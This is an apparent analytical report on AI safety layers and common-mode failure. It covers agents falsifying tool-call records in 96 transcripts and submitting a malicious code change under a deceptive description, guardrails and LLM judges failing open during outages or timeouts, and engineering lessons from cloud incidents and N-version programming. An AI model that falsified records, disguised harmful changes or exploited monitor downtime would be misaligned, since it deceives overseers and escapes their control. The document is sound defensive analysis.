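OpenAI's report says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". A post on the forum LessWrong, *the agents used better integrity primitives than their*, calls this false and points to the 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls.

The accounts conflict if those transcripts are the logs OpenAI meant. But OpenAI may have meant other records, since no grading model read the transcripts and the reasoning monitor wasn't running. It may also have meant that agents didn't change any entries after the system recorded them, which would fit Wijk and colleagues' findings. OpenAI doesn't explain which logs it meant or what it counted as an effect. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it.

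OpenAI's statement could therefore still be true despite this evidence, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A complete, unaltered log can still contain a false result if the result was false when it reached the log.

The LessWrong post recommends that software outside the agent's reach sign every record of a tool call and link the records, so that any later change is detectable. The agents adopted a simpler version. Their message board could not verify who wrote a message. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages.

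Signatures would protect the coding-agent company's logs against later changes, but they would do less about false results, the problem the investigators found. If an agent controls the software that runs commands, the signer can confirm only which command it sent and which answer came back. To learn what ran, the company needs a second record from outside the agent's control, such as one from a sensor on the host machine that logs each program as it starts. It could then compare the two records and investigate any mismatch.

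### Investigating a model with the same model

Most of the transcripts were too long for the investigators to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest had run on the persistent research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

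Wijk and colleagues caution that the analysis agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified commands also missed some cases that the investigators knew about, so the count of 96 is a minimum.

The second concern is that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent in the incident had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarized this did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent, running on the same model, review the case. It made the problem worse by suggesting that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the message board had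 approved the change.

Third, the model might have misled them deliberately. They noticed no lies but are not confident they would have detected any. They also point out that reading transcripts full of agents cooperating to break rules could have made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to do the same.

These limits affect some findings more than others. If an analysis agent reports a falsified command, a person can check that part of the transcript, but a report of finding nothing is much harder to verify. The finding that 96 transcripts contained falsified commands is therefore stronger than the findings that no agent changed earlier entries and that agents rarely tried to hide from humans.

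Some checks didn't rely only on the model's judgement. In one, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems, so an error in how OpenAI collected the data could have affected both.

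Using another company's model would have avoided relying on a participant in the incident, but it would not have removed every shared error, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A second model could also help to estimate how many transcripts the first had missed. Suppose one model finds 96 transcripts with falsified commands and another finds 80, with 60 on both lists. The second model has found 60 of the first one's 96, or 62.5%. If it finds the same share of all such transcripts, there are 80 / 0.625 = 128 in total, 12 of which neither model found. If the models tend to miss the same transcripts, the overlap is misleadingly large and the real total is higher than 128. Investigators could test for this by planting falsified records of several kinds among the transcripts and counting how many each model misses.

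## What happens to safety layers when the cloud goes down?

If a cloud failure stops a model and all of its safety layers at once, customers lose the service, but the model produces nothing unsafe. The danger is a partial failure, in which the model keeps answering after its guardrail, identity check or log store has stopped. Unlike bugs that silently corrupt a model's output, these failures usually produce an error, and the outcome depends on how the surrounding software handles it.

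In the coding-agent service, the danger depends on which part stops:

| What stops | What can happen if the agent keeps working |
|---|---|
| Input classifier | The agent reads hostile files that nothing has checked |
| LLM judge | Commands run without approval |
| Identity service | Programs that already hold valid keys carry on, but staff can't sign in to stop them |
| Log store | The agent leaves no record, and the monitoring software has nothing to search |
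| Sandbox manager | Existing sandboxes keep running, but staff can't shut them down |

The first two dangers arise only if the guardrail fails open. The other three can arise even if every guardrail fails closed, because the agent may not need a log entry or a staff login to run its next command.

### Choosing between fail-open and fail-closed

If the judge is unavailable 0.1% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails open, the agent's commands run unchecked during that time. If it fails closed, customers have an outage even though the agent is working.

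Failing open raises the judge's average miss rate over the month from m to m + u(1 − m), where u is the share of the time that the judge is unavailable. With 43 minutes of downtime a month (u ≈ 0.1%), a judge that normally misses 5% of dangerous commands would miss 5.1%, while one that normally misses 0.01% would miss 0.11%, or eleven times as many. Failing open therefore increases the miss rate proportionally more for better judges. These averages assume that attacks arrive evenly through the month, but an attacker who can detect or cause downtime could send every attack while the judge is unavailable.

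Failing closed has its own risks. A process plant usually has a safe state that its protection system can bring it to, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a customer's database may leave the database unusable. The company could instead fail closed only for some types of command. While the judge is down, the agent could still read files and run tests in the sandbox, but it would have to wait to delete data or publish code. Fixed rules would have to sort the commands, since the judge isn't available to do it.

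The location of the judge matters too. Suppose every cloud region fails completely for 43 minutes a month, and different regions fail at different times:

| | Agent and judge in one region | Agent and judge in separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge fails open | 43 minutes of outage, none unguarded | 43 minutes of outage and another 43 unguarded |
| Judge fails closed | 43 minutes of outage, none unguarded | 86 minutes of outage, none unguarded |

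Running the judge in the same region as the agent is better in both rows, because the judge is never missing while the agent is running. This advantage disappears if a failure stops only some of a region's services, as happened at Amazon in October 2025. The log store differs from the judge because a copy in another region lets staff investigate while the first region is down.

### Timeouts, retries and overload

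A slow guardrail can become unavailable even without an outage, because the program calling it waits only for a set time, called the timeout, before treating it as failed. Suppose the guardrail needs more than a second to check 1% of commands. With a one-second timeout and a fail-open setting, those commands run unchecked, and a task with 50 commands has about a 40% chance of including at least one unchecked command. An attacker can make an attack more likely to get through by repeating it or by hiding it in a long file that takes longer to check.

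Programs often retry failed calls, which adds to the load. Suppose a guardrail can handle 1,000 checks a second, 1,100 requests arrive each second, and the calling program tries each request up to three times. If the guardrail rejects the excess at random, retries raise the load to about 1,800 checks a second, so a 10% overload becomes 80%, and about 9% of requests still fail all three times. The result is worse if the guardrail also spends time on checks whose callers have given up.

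Quotas can have the same effect on a guardrail that is working properly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Bedrock model service deliberately rejects requests when a customer exceeds a limit, such as the number of requests per minute. If the agent and the judge share a quota, a busy agent can leave too little for the judge. Guardrails that run on the same overloaded chips also tend to time out together, and if they all fail open, none of them checks the affected requests.

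### What cloud filters do when they cannot finish

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request to the Azure OpenAI service "still completes without content filtering" if the filter is down or too slow. The reply has the usual HTTP success code, but the field for the filter's results contains an error message, which Microsoft advises customers to check for. A program can make the filter fail closed by discarding any reply with this message, but if it checks only the success code, it will show the user an unfiltered answer.

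Discarding the reply doesn't help if the user has already read it. Microsoft's 2024 documentation, *Content filtering*, describes an optional mode for approved customers that displays text immediately and checks it afterwards. The warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. Customers who chose this mode got faster replies but accepted that users could read a short stretch of any harmful answer before the filter flagged it.

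Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter that also fails open. However, the default can change when a customer reaches a filter through another company's software. MuleSoft, which makes software that connects business systems, documents a gateway that calls Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, and LiteLLM documents one that calls Google's Model Armor.

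| Filter or monitor | Software that calls it | Default if the check can't finish |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Azure OpenAI | Returns the answer unfiltered |
| Model Armor | Google's agent platform | Continues without screening |
| Model Armor | LiteLLM | Blocks attachments that it can't scan |
| Bedrock Guardrails | MuleSoft's gateway | Rejects the request after five seconds |
| External threat detection | Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Allows the action after one second |

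The two Model Armor rows show that a company can't tell how its guardrail fails from the guardrail's name alone. LiteLLM's and MuleSoft's customers can switch to failing open, while customers of Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, can switch to failing closed. Copilot Studio can ask an outside monitor for approval before an agent uses a tool. If the monitor doesn't reply within a second, "the agent assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft. Administrators can choose to block the action instead, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. Like the judge in the coding-agent service, the monitor approves actions, so this choice affects what an agent does as well as what it writes.

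Google's platform skips screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region handling the request. But if the region has Model Armor and lacks the customer's template, the file that specifies what to screen for, the request fails. A company that moves its traffic during an outage to a region without Model Armor could therefore lose screening even though Model Armor itself hasn't failed.

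*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, warns that a normal answer with no sign of blocking doesn't prove that screening took place. It recommends recording skipped checks separately from checks that found nothing. Without that record, operators could mistake an hour when the filter was down for an hour without attacks.

### AWS: servers kept running without their management system

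The AWS failure of October 2025 began in us-east-1, a group of data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that manages the network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Three copies of an updating program, each in a separate zone, keep DynamoDB's entry current, so that updates continue if one fails.

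On 19 October, one copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. The copy that had applied the newer list was deleting outdated lists, and it deleted the old one, which was now in use. DynamoDB's name then led to no address, and none of the three copies could repair the entry. AWS had added the copies for reliability, but this failure could not have happened with only one, because it required one copy to overwrite another's work.

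The failure lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 23:48 Pacific time to 14:20 the next day, although engineers had restored the DNS entry by 02:25. Much of the delay came from overload. The system that manages AWS's physical machines must regularly renew a "lease" on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system before it made progress.

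SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity and Amazon's assistant Alexa+ among the services users could not reach. Converge Digest counts more than 75 affected AWS services, including SageMaker, which companies use to build and run AI models, and CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' accounts.

These accounts describe lost service, and none mentions a model that answered without its guardrails. That is weak evidence that no model did, because when a filter fails open, the unchecked answer can look like any other.

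The outage did create the conditions for partial failure. Servers that customers had already started kept running, but those on physical machines that had lost their leases could not change state, for example by shutting down or restarting, until the machines got new leases. AWS finished renewing the leases at 05:28. Many attempts to sign in to its management console also failed until 01:25. AWS reports no such case, but a company with a misbehaving agent that night might have found it running on a healthy server that staff could not shut down through AWS.

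Temporary keys could have limited the damage, because an agent that could not renew its key would have lost access when the old one expired. The service that issues these keys had errors during two periods of the outage. A permanent key would have kept working as long as the systems that accept it did.

Two of AWS's own checks also failed in ways that apply to guardrails:

- AWS had designed its customer support site to skip an account check if the check failed. During the outage, the check returned wrong answers instead of errors, so the site treated them as genuine and blocked legitimate users.
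- A system that tests whether servers are healthy began to reject good ones, because their network connections were not ready. It took so many out of use that engineers switched off part of the automatic response for about four and a half hours. That response protects against broken servers, so AWS temporarily gave up one protection to restore service.

### Cloudflare: a bot detector stopped the traffic it protected

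Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up pages and blocks attacks. The company estimates that about 20% of websites use it. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file for its bot-detection system stopped much of its traffic.

Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries in the list of features that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. The model normally uses about 60 features, and the software that handles traffic had room for 200. The faulty list exceeded that limit and crashed the software on machines across the network. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, also place the errors at the point where the bot detector tried to evaluate requests.

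Cloudflare's global outage on November 18, 2025 began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*, an article on a technology site, lists ChatGPT among the affected services.

The same file had different effects on two versions of Cloudflare's software. The newer version returned error pages. The older version kept passing requests but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away many real people. Websites that didn't use the score were unaffected. A company that tests how a guardrail fails on one version of its software can't assume the next version will fail the same way.

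#### Lost protection as well as lost service

According to Cloudflare, some of its products stopped and others kept running with weaker protection. Cloudflare Access, which checks users' identities before they reach a company's internal applications, failed closed. Most new logins failed, and none of the affected users reached the application. The email security product kept delivering mail but lost a source of information about suspicious senders. It became worse at detecting spam, and some of its checks for newly registered web addresses didn't run. Cloudflare observed no critical harm to customers from this.

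Customers' own decisions caused a larger loss of protection. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reports that some websites routed their traffic around Cloudflare to stay online, and so lost its firewall and bot blocking. Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS estimated that several prominent sites did this over about eight hours. One company he was working with saw a surge in logged activity and was still trying to separate attacks from noise.

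Turner's estimate is longer than Cloudflare's outage, so if he is right, some sites probably stayed unprotected after Cloudflare recovered. He also suggested that attackers could see from public DNS records which sites had dropped their protection. Neither he nor Cloudflare reported a confirmed break-in.

The coding-agent company could face the same pressure. A judge that fails closed protects customers only until someone disables it to get the agent working again. The company would have to decide in advance who may turn it off, which commands would remain blocked, and how staff would confirm that the judge was back on.

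Many websites couldn't bypass Cloudflare because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed, so most customers without an open session couldn't sign in to change their settings. This prolonged their outages but probably also kept some of them behind Cloudflare's defences. After the original fault was fixed, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the control panel again for almost an hour.

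Cloudflare's monitoring and debugging software slowed traffic further because it used so much processing power to collect extra information about each error. The engineers also suspected an attack at first, partly because Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time. That page runs on infrastructure that doesn't depend on Cloudflare, and its failure turned out to be a coincidence.

### CrowdStrike: a security product disabled its hosts

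CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, a routine update crashed millions of the Windows machines the sensor was protecting (The Hacker News, 2024).

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the fault. New versions of the sensor go through extensive tests, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. Smaller update files, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, go out much faster. A program checks each file before release, but a bug in that program let a faulty one pass. When the sensor read the file, it tried to use memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

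The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Withdrawing it did not restart computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. A company that estimates its risk from how quickly it can withdraw a bad update may therefore badly underestimate its recovery time.

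CrowdStrike's reviews don't name any affected AI services. A crashed computer can't run an agent, so the sensor and any agent on the same machine stopped together. The Mac and Linux versions of the sensor were not affected. If the coding-agent company had run its agent on Linux and its log store on Windows, with the sensor on both, the outage would have been limited to the log store, and the agent could have kept working without a record.

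The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures both began with small data files that companies send out quickly to keep up with new attacks. Guardrails have similar files, such as lists of newly discovered jailbreaks. Sending such a list to every server at once protects customers sooner, but it also spreads any mistake in the list to all of them. After its failure, CrowdStrike planned to release its files to a small group of machines first and to give customers more control over when they receive them.

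### The outages of November 2026

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, describe a run of failures within a week:

| Date | Organization | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, workplace tools and the AI assistant Copilot | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
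| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network failure that stopped flights across the US for more than four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, app and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical problem |
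| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance, and patching according to the director of national intelligence |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Most of the known explanations involve different faults in different systems, which supports the claim that the failures were not linked. Microsoft also said that AI and agents had not caused its outage. Copilot became unavailable, and the report mentions no AI system that kept running without its safety layers.

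The NSA outage has one indirect link to AI. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations were hurrying to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA said its network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Both statements can be true if the maintenance included the patches.

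Clayton's explanation covers only the NSA, so it doesn't show that the other outages were common-mode failures. But urgent patches can be a shared trigger, because many organizations install the same change at about the same time and with less testing than usual. On the day of the NSA outage, US authorities urged organizations to patch a Java flaw that a security company had found with AI's help. A similar alert could require the coding-agent company to restart its judge, log store and sandbox hosts within hours of one another. If the log store then failed to start and nobody had configured the agent to wait for it, the agent would resume work with no record of its actions.

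## What has safety engineering learned about diverse design?

Engineers who design nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft defend against common-mode failure mainly by keeping protection systems separate from the equipment they protect and by using diverse designs for some redundant parts. Experiments over four decades have found that diverse design helps, but usually far less than the product rule predicts.

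### Nuclear plants: two ways to stop a reactor

The US government asked reactor manufacturers in 1969 to examine their designs for common-mode failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance on digital control systems, lists the current design rules. Plants must limit the connections between the control system, which runs the reactor, and the protection system, which shuts it down. They also need two independent ways to control the nuclear reaction, based on different principles. One must use control rods. The other often dissolves boron in the cooling water to absorb neutrons, which still works if a fault jams the rods.

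When analogue protection equipment failed together, engineers could usually assume that the cause was slow, such as corrosion. They can't assume this about software. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, sets out a procedure that the NRC published in 1994. Analysts divide the protection system into blocks, assume that a shared fault disables similar blocks together, and check whether something else would still handle each possible accident. To decide whether two blocks are different enough, they consider six kinds of diversity:

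| Kind of diversity | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, build and test the system | Separate teams with separate managers |
| Design | The technical approach | An analogue circuit and a digital one |
| Software | The program | Two programs with different algorithms |
| Functional | The physical action | Control rods and boron |
| Signal | The measurement that triggers protection | Neutron level and coolant pressure |
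| Equipment | The hardware | Controllers from two manufacturers |

Each kind of diversity protects against different faults. Two teams can write very different programs, but if both programs read the same broken sensor, both will get the wrong answer. A second sensor solves that problem but doesn't protect against a programming mistake.

Since 1993, NRC policy has required plants with digital protection to assess what a common-mode failure would do during each accident in their safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection and documented reasons to believe the same fault would not disable it too. This backup can be ordinary equipment if it is good enough for the job. Operators also need displays and controls to act by hand if the computers fail.

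In 2023, the NRC's commissioners widened this policy. Plants may now use risk estimates to justify their designs, in some cases without a diverse automatic backup. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, published in 2010, includes a way to score how diverse a system is, but the regulator warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score alone can't justify a design. The industry has decades of practice but still has no accepted number for how much diversity is enough.

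*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes how Canada's CANDU reactors use two different computer systems, each of which triggers its own shutdown mechanism. The computers don't vote, so there is no voting device whose failure could disable both.

### Process plants: separate safety controllers

Refineries and chemical plants follow IEC 61511, an international safety standard. It distinguishes the control system, which runs the process, from the safety system, which shuts it down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Unless the control system also meets the standard, engineers must keep the two separate enough that a control fault can't compromise the safety functions. A sensor shared by the two systems needs special analysis.

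The redundant channels inside a safety system can still fail together. IEC 61508, the broader standard behind IEC 61511, has a checklist for estimating β, the share of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. Engineers earn points for measures such as running the cables separately, having different people design each channel, maintaining the channels at different times, and tracing every failure to its root cause. Frequent automatic self-tests also earn points, because they can reveal the first failure before a second one follows. The total gives a value for β:

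| Score | β for controllers | β for sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

These values apply to a pair of channels when either one is enough. The 2010 edition adjusts them for other arrangements, for example by halving β if any one of three channels is enough and raising it by half if two of the three must work. This partly corrects the beta-factor model's assumption that every shared cause disables every channel.

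The checklist gives points for precautions that engineers believe will help, and it covers only hardware failures. The coding-agent company couldn't use it to rate two LLM judges. In Yang's tests, the Haiku and Opus judges shared about half their misses, which corresponds to a β of nearly 50%, while the worst score in the table gives a β of 10%.

#### Triton: an attack on the safety system

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, each with three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result. This voting protects against the random failure of one processor.

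The attackers reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. A physical key switch on each controller could have blocked changes to its program, but someone had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. The attackers then installed malware, later named Triton, that could have let them change or disable the plant's automatic shutdown. The three processors offered little protection because one attack worked on all of them.

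The plant was lucky that the attackers made a mistake. A check between the redundant processors failed, the controllers shut the process down safely, and investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. The redundancy would not have stopped a more competent attacker.

Putting the safety controllers on separate hardware had not been enough, because the attackers could reach them from the plant's networks through the workstation. The coding-agent company would have the same weakness if its sandbox, judge and log store ran on separate servers but accepted updates from one administrator's laptop.

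### Aircraft: different computers in one cockpit

Aircraft can't always shut down after a fault, so their flight controls have to keep working. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* gives the Airbus A310 as an early example of diverse software. Two programs on different microprocessors controlled its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected itself. This was acceptable because the crew could land safely without it.

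Later Airbus designs let the aircraft continue operating after two units disagree. Each flight-control computer belongs to what Bishop calls a diverse self-checking pair, in which one unit controls and a different one monitors it. If they disagree too much, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over. The A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and manufacturers. Each type has one program for control and another for monitoring, so the aircraft uses four different programs.

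Boeing chose a different mix for the 777. Each of its three primary flight computers has three channels, with processors from AMD, Motorola and Intel. The channels run the same source code, compiled with different compilers. This can catch a fault in one chip or compiler, like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, but a mistake in the source code will be in all nine channels. Boeing relied on testing and review to find such mistakes. Both manufacturers also kept mechanical links to a few control surfaces in case the computers failed.

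### Ariane 5: a backup with the same fault

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket had two identical units for measuring its position and motion, one active and the other running as a backup. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both failed within a tenth of a second of each other, less than 40 seconds after the main engine started.

According to the official inquiry, each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, and the software had no protection for that case. The backup unit failed first, then the active unit failed in the same way and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The computer treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and self-destructed.

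Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the number had always fitted. Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because that had been useful on Ariane 4. The designers had assumed that a unit would fail only because of a random hardware fault, so they had programmed it to shut down and leave the work to its backup. That made sense for a broken chip, but in this case a software error shut down both units.

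A backup designed by a different team might have saved the rocket if that team had chosen a larger number format. But the inquiry found that the requirements for the units did not include Ariane 5's planned flight path, so a second team working from the same requirements would also have had no reason to expect such a high speed.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In the 1980s, supporters of N-version programming hoped to avoid such failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. Their reliability estimates assumed that the versions would fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

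They gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to check radar readings against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

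The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases. They compared each program's 241 outputs for each case with those of a carefully tested reference program, and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that the million cases represented about 20 years of use.

Of the programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Given their individual failure rates, two or more independent programs would have failed together on only about 126 cases. The difference was 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

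Some pairs of programs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

#### What went wrong in the programs

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Other students, when testing whether three points lay on a line, checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180.

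The 180-degree mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the programs used it differently. The first program also failed every time the second did. A developer who compared only the failure counts might have concluded that these were separate problems.

The shared faults arose because the students found the same parts of the problem hard. Knight and Leveson's experiment therefore supports Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the faults, since researchers had already corrected ambiguities in it during an earlier experiment.

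#### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said the students in the experiment had worked casually, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, had produced different results.

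Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered these points nearly five years after they first presented their results:

- **Quality.** Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, a lower rate than in any of the critics' experiments that reported one.
- **Testing.** The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to screen out unsuitable ones.
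- **Diversity.** The critics' specification ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. The specification for the anti-missile system described only what the program should do.
- **Different results.** The critics had counted identical faults in the code and had not tested statistically whether the programs failed on the same cases. Different faults can also make programs fail together.

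In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, researchers including one of the critics also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is the strongest part of the reply, because the programming teams had used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. The objection about students is harder to dismiss, but it applies equally to the critics' own experiments.

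Bishop later identified a feature of the anti-missile problem that could have exaggerated the overlap. The specification often combines conditions with "or", so a program's mistake about one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. The mistake affects the combined result only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program.

Suppose the other conditions are all false on a share P₀ of inputs, and two programs make independent internal errors at rates a and b. Their visible failure rates are P₀a and P₀b, so under the product rule they should fail together at a rate of P₀²ab. The actual rate is P₀ab, which is 1/P₀ times as high. If P₀ is 10%, the programs fail together ten times as often as predicted, even though their internal errors are independent. Bishop suggests that the anti-missile problem may be close to a worst case for this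 effect.

This matters more for how large the overlap is than for whether it exists. The NASA programs did a navigation task that left little room for hidden errors, and they still failed together.

### What diversity still buys

Knight and Leveson stressed that they had rejected only the assumption of independence, not N-version programming itself. In their data, a majority vote of three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. Voting cut failures by a factor of 15 to 20.

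Other experiments had mixed results. Bishop reports that the average group of three NASA programs failed a quarter as often as a single program, although majority voting masked every failure in 60–80% of the groups, depending on the operating mode. In a later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the average group did 13 times better than a single program. The Iowa and Rockwell programs had been tested more and shared fewer faults.

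Testing was less effective at removing faults in the specification than the programmers' own mistakes. In a German experiment on reactor software, 12 of the original 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification.

In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 89,402 programs for 60 specifications and found that using different programming languages gave a real but apparently small benefit.

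Diversity also works best with programs that are already good. Bishop calculates the chance that a group of programs can't be trusted to hide every fault, pessimistically assuming that all faulty programs fail in the same way. The table applies this calculation to three levels of program quality. In the last column, either program can trigger the safe action on its own, as most guardrails can.

| Chance that one program is faulty | Chance that a majority of three are faulty | Chance that both of two are faulty |
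|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

In this calculation, voting among three programs cuts the risk more than thirtyfold if the programs are good, but doesn't reduce it if they are poor. The result doesn't carry over directly to guardrails based on language models, because they all miss some attacks, so none is free of faults.

Developers can also use multiple versions to find faults before deployment. In back-to-back testing, they run the versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. When researchers tried this on three versions of a reactor protection program, they found 31 of 33 known faults without working out the correct outputs in advance. The method misses any fault that makes all the versions produce the same wrong output.

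### Ethereum: several programs for one network

Ethereum, a public blockchain, is a large current example of diverse software. Thousands of computers maintain its shared record of transactions. Their operators, called validators, can choose among several separately written programs, called clients, that follow the same rules. They vote on each new block of transactions, and a block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the voting power support it.

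On 4 December 2025, a fault disabled nearly all the computers running a blockchain client called Prysm. According to *Mainnet postmortems*, incident reports by Prysm's developers at Offchain Labs, the trouble began with votes from computers that had probably fallen behind the rest of the network. Prysm checked each vote by reconstructing an old state of the blockchain, which took a lot of computing power. Some machines attempted more than 700 of these reconstructions at once and could no longer do their normal work.

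Voting participation fell to 75%, and the network missed 248 of 1,344 opportunities to add a block. The developers announced a workaround within two hours of the first problems, and participation was above 95% less than three hours later. The faulty code had been on test networks for a month, but nothing had triggered it.

Ethereum's users noticed little because other clients kept working. Offchain Labs says the outcome would have been worse if Prysm had been more popular. A fault in a client with more than a third of the network would have stopped blocks from becoming final for a time, and a fault in one with more than two-thirds could have made an invalid record final. Protection depends on how evenly validators are spread among clients as well as on the number of clients.

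The incident may also have weakened that protection, because validators who abandon a faulty program can end up depending on the same replacement. Eight days later, another client, Lighthouse, may have had more than 56% of the network, which the developers link to the incident.

#### When several clients fail together

Prysm and another client, Teku, had failed in a similar way in May 2023. Both used too much computing power to check old votes. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, and blocks stopped becoming final twice, the second time for about an hour. Lighthouse kept working because it ignored the old votes.

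Lighthouse was also among the clients that sent such votes when another part of the software stopped responding. Separately written programs can therefore trigger each other's faults. Lighthouse's developers chose to ignore old votes, but this also had a drawback. If the network had split into competing versions of the record, Prysm's more thorough checks would have helped it find the right one.

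A shared setting caused a different failure on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks, in February 2025. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five teams behind one type of client had not set the correct address for validators' deposits. According to Sigma Prime, which develops Lighthouse, more than two-thirds of the network ran one of those three clients and voted for an invalid block, outvoting validators on the two correct clients. Writing the five programs separately gave little protection against a wrong value that most of them shared.

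### Does the lesson change when AI writes the code?

N-version programming never became common, partly because a company had to pay several teams to do the same job. Coding agents make extra versions cheap, but those versions are worth having only if they fail differently enough.

#### Knight–Leveson with coding agents

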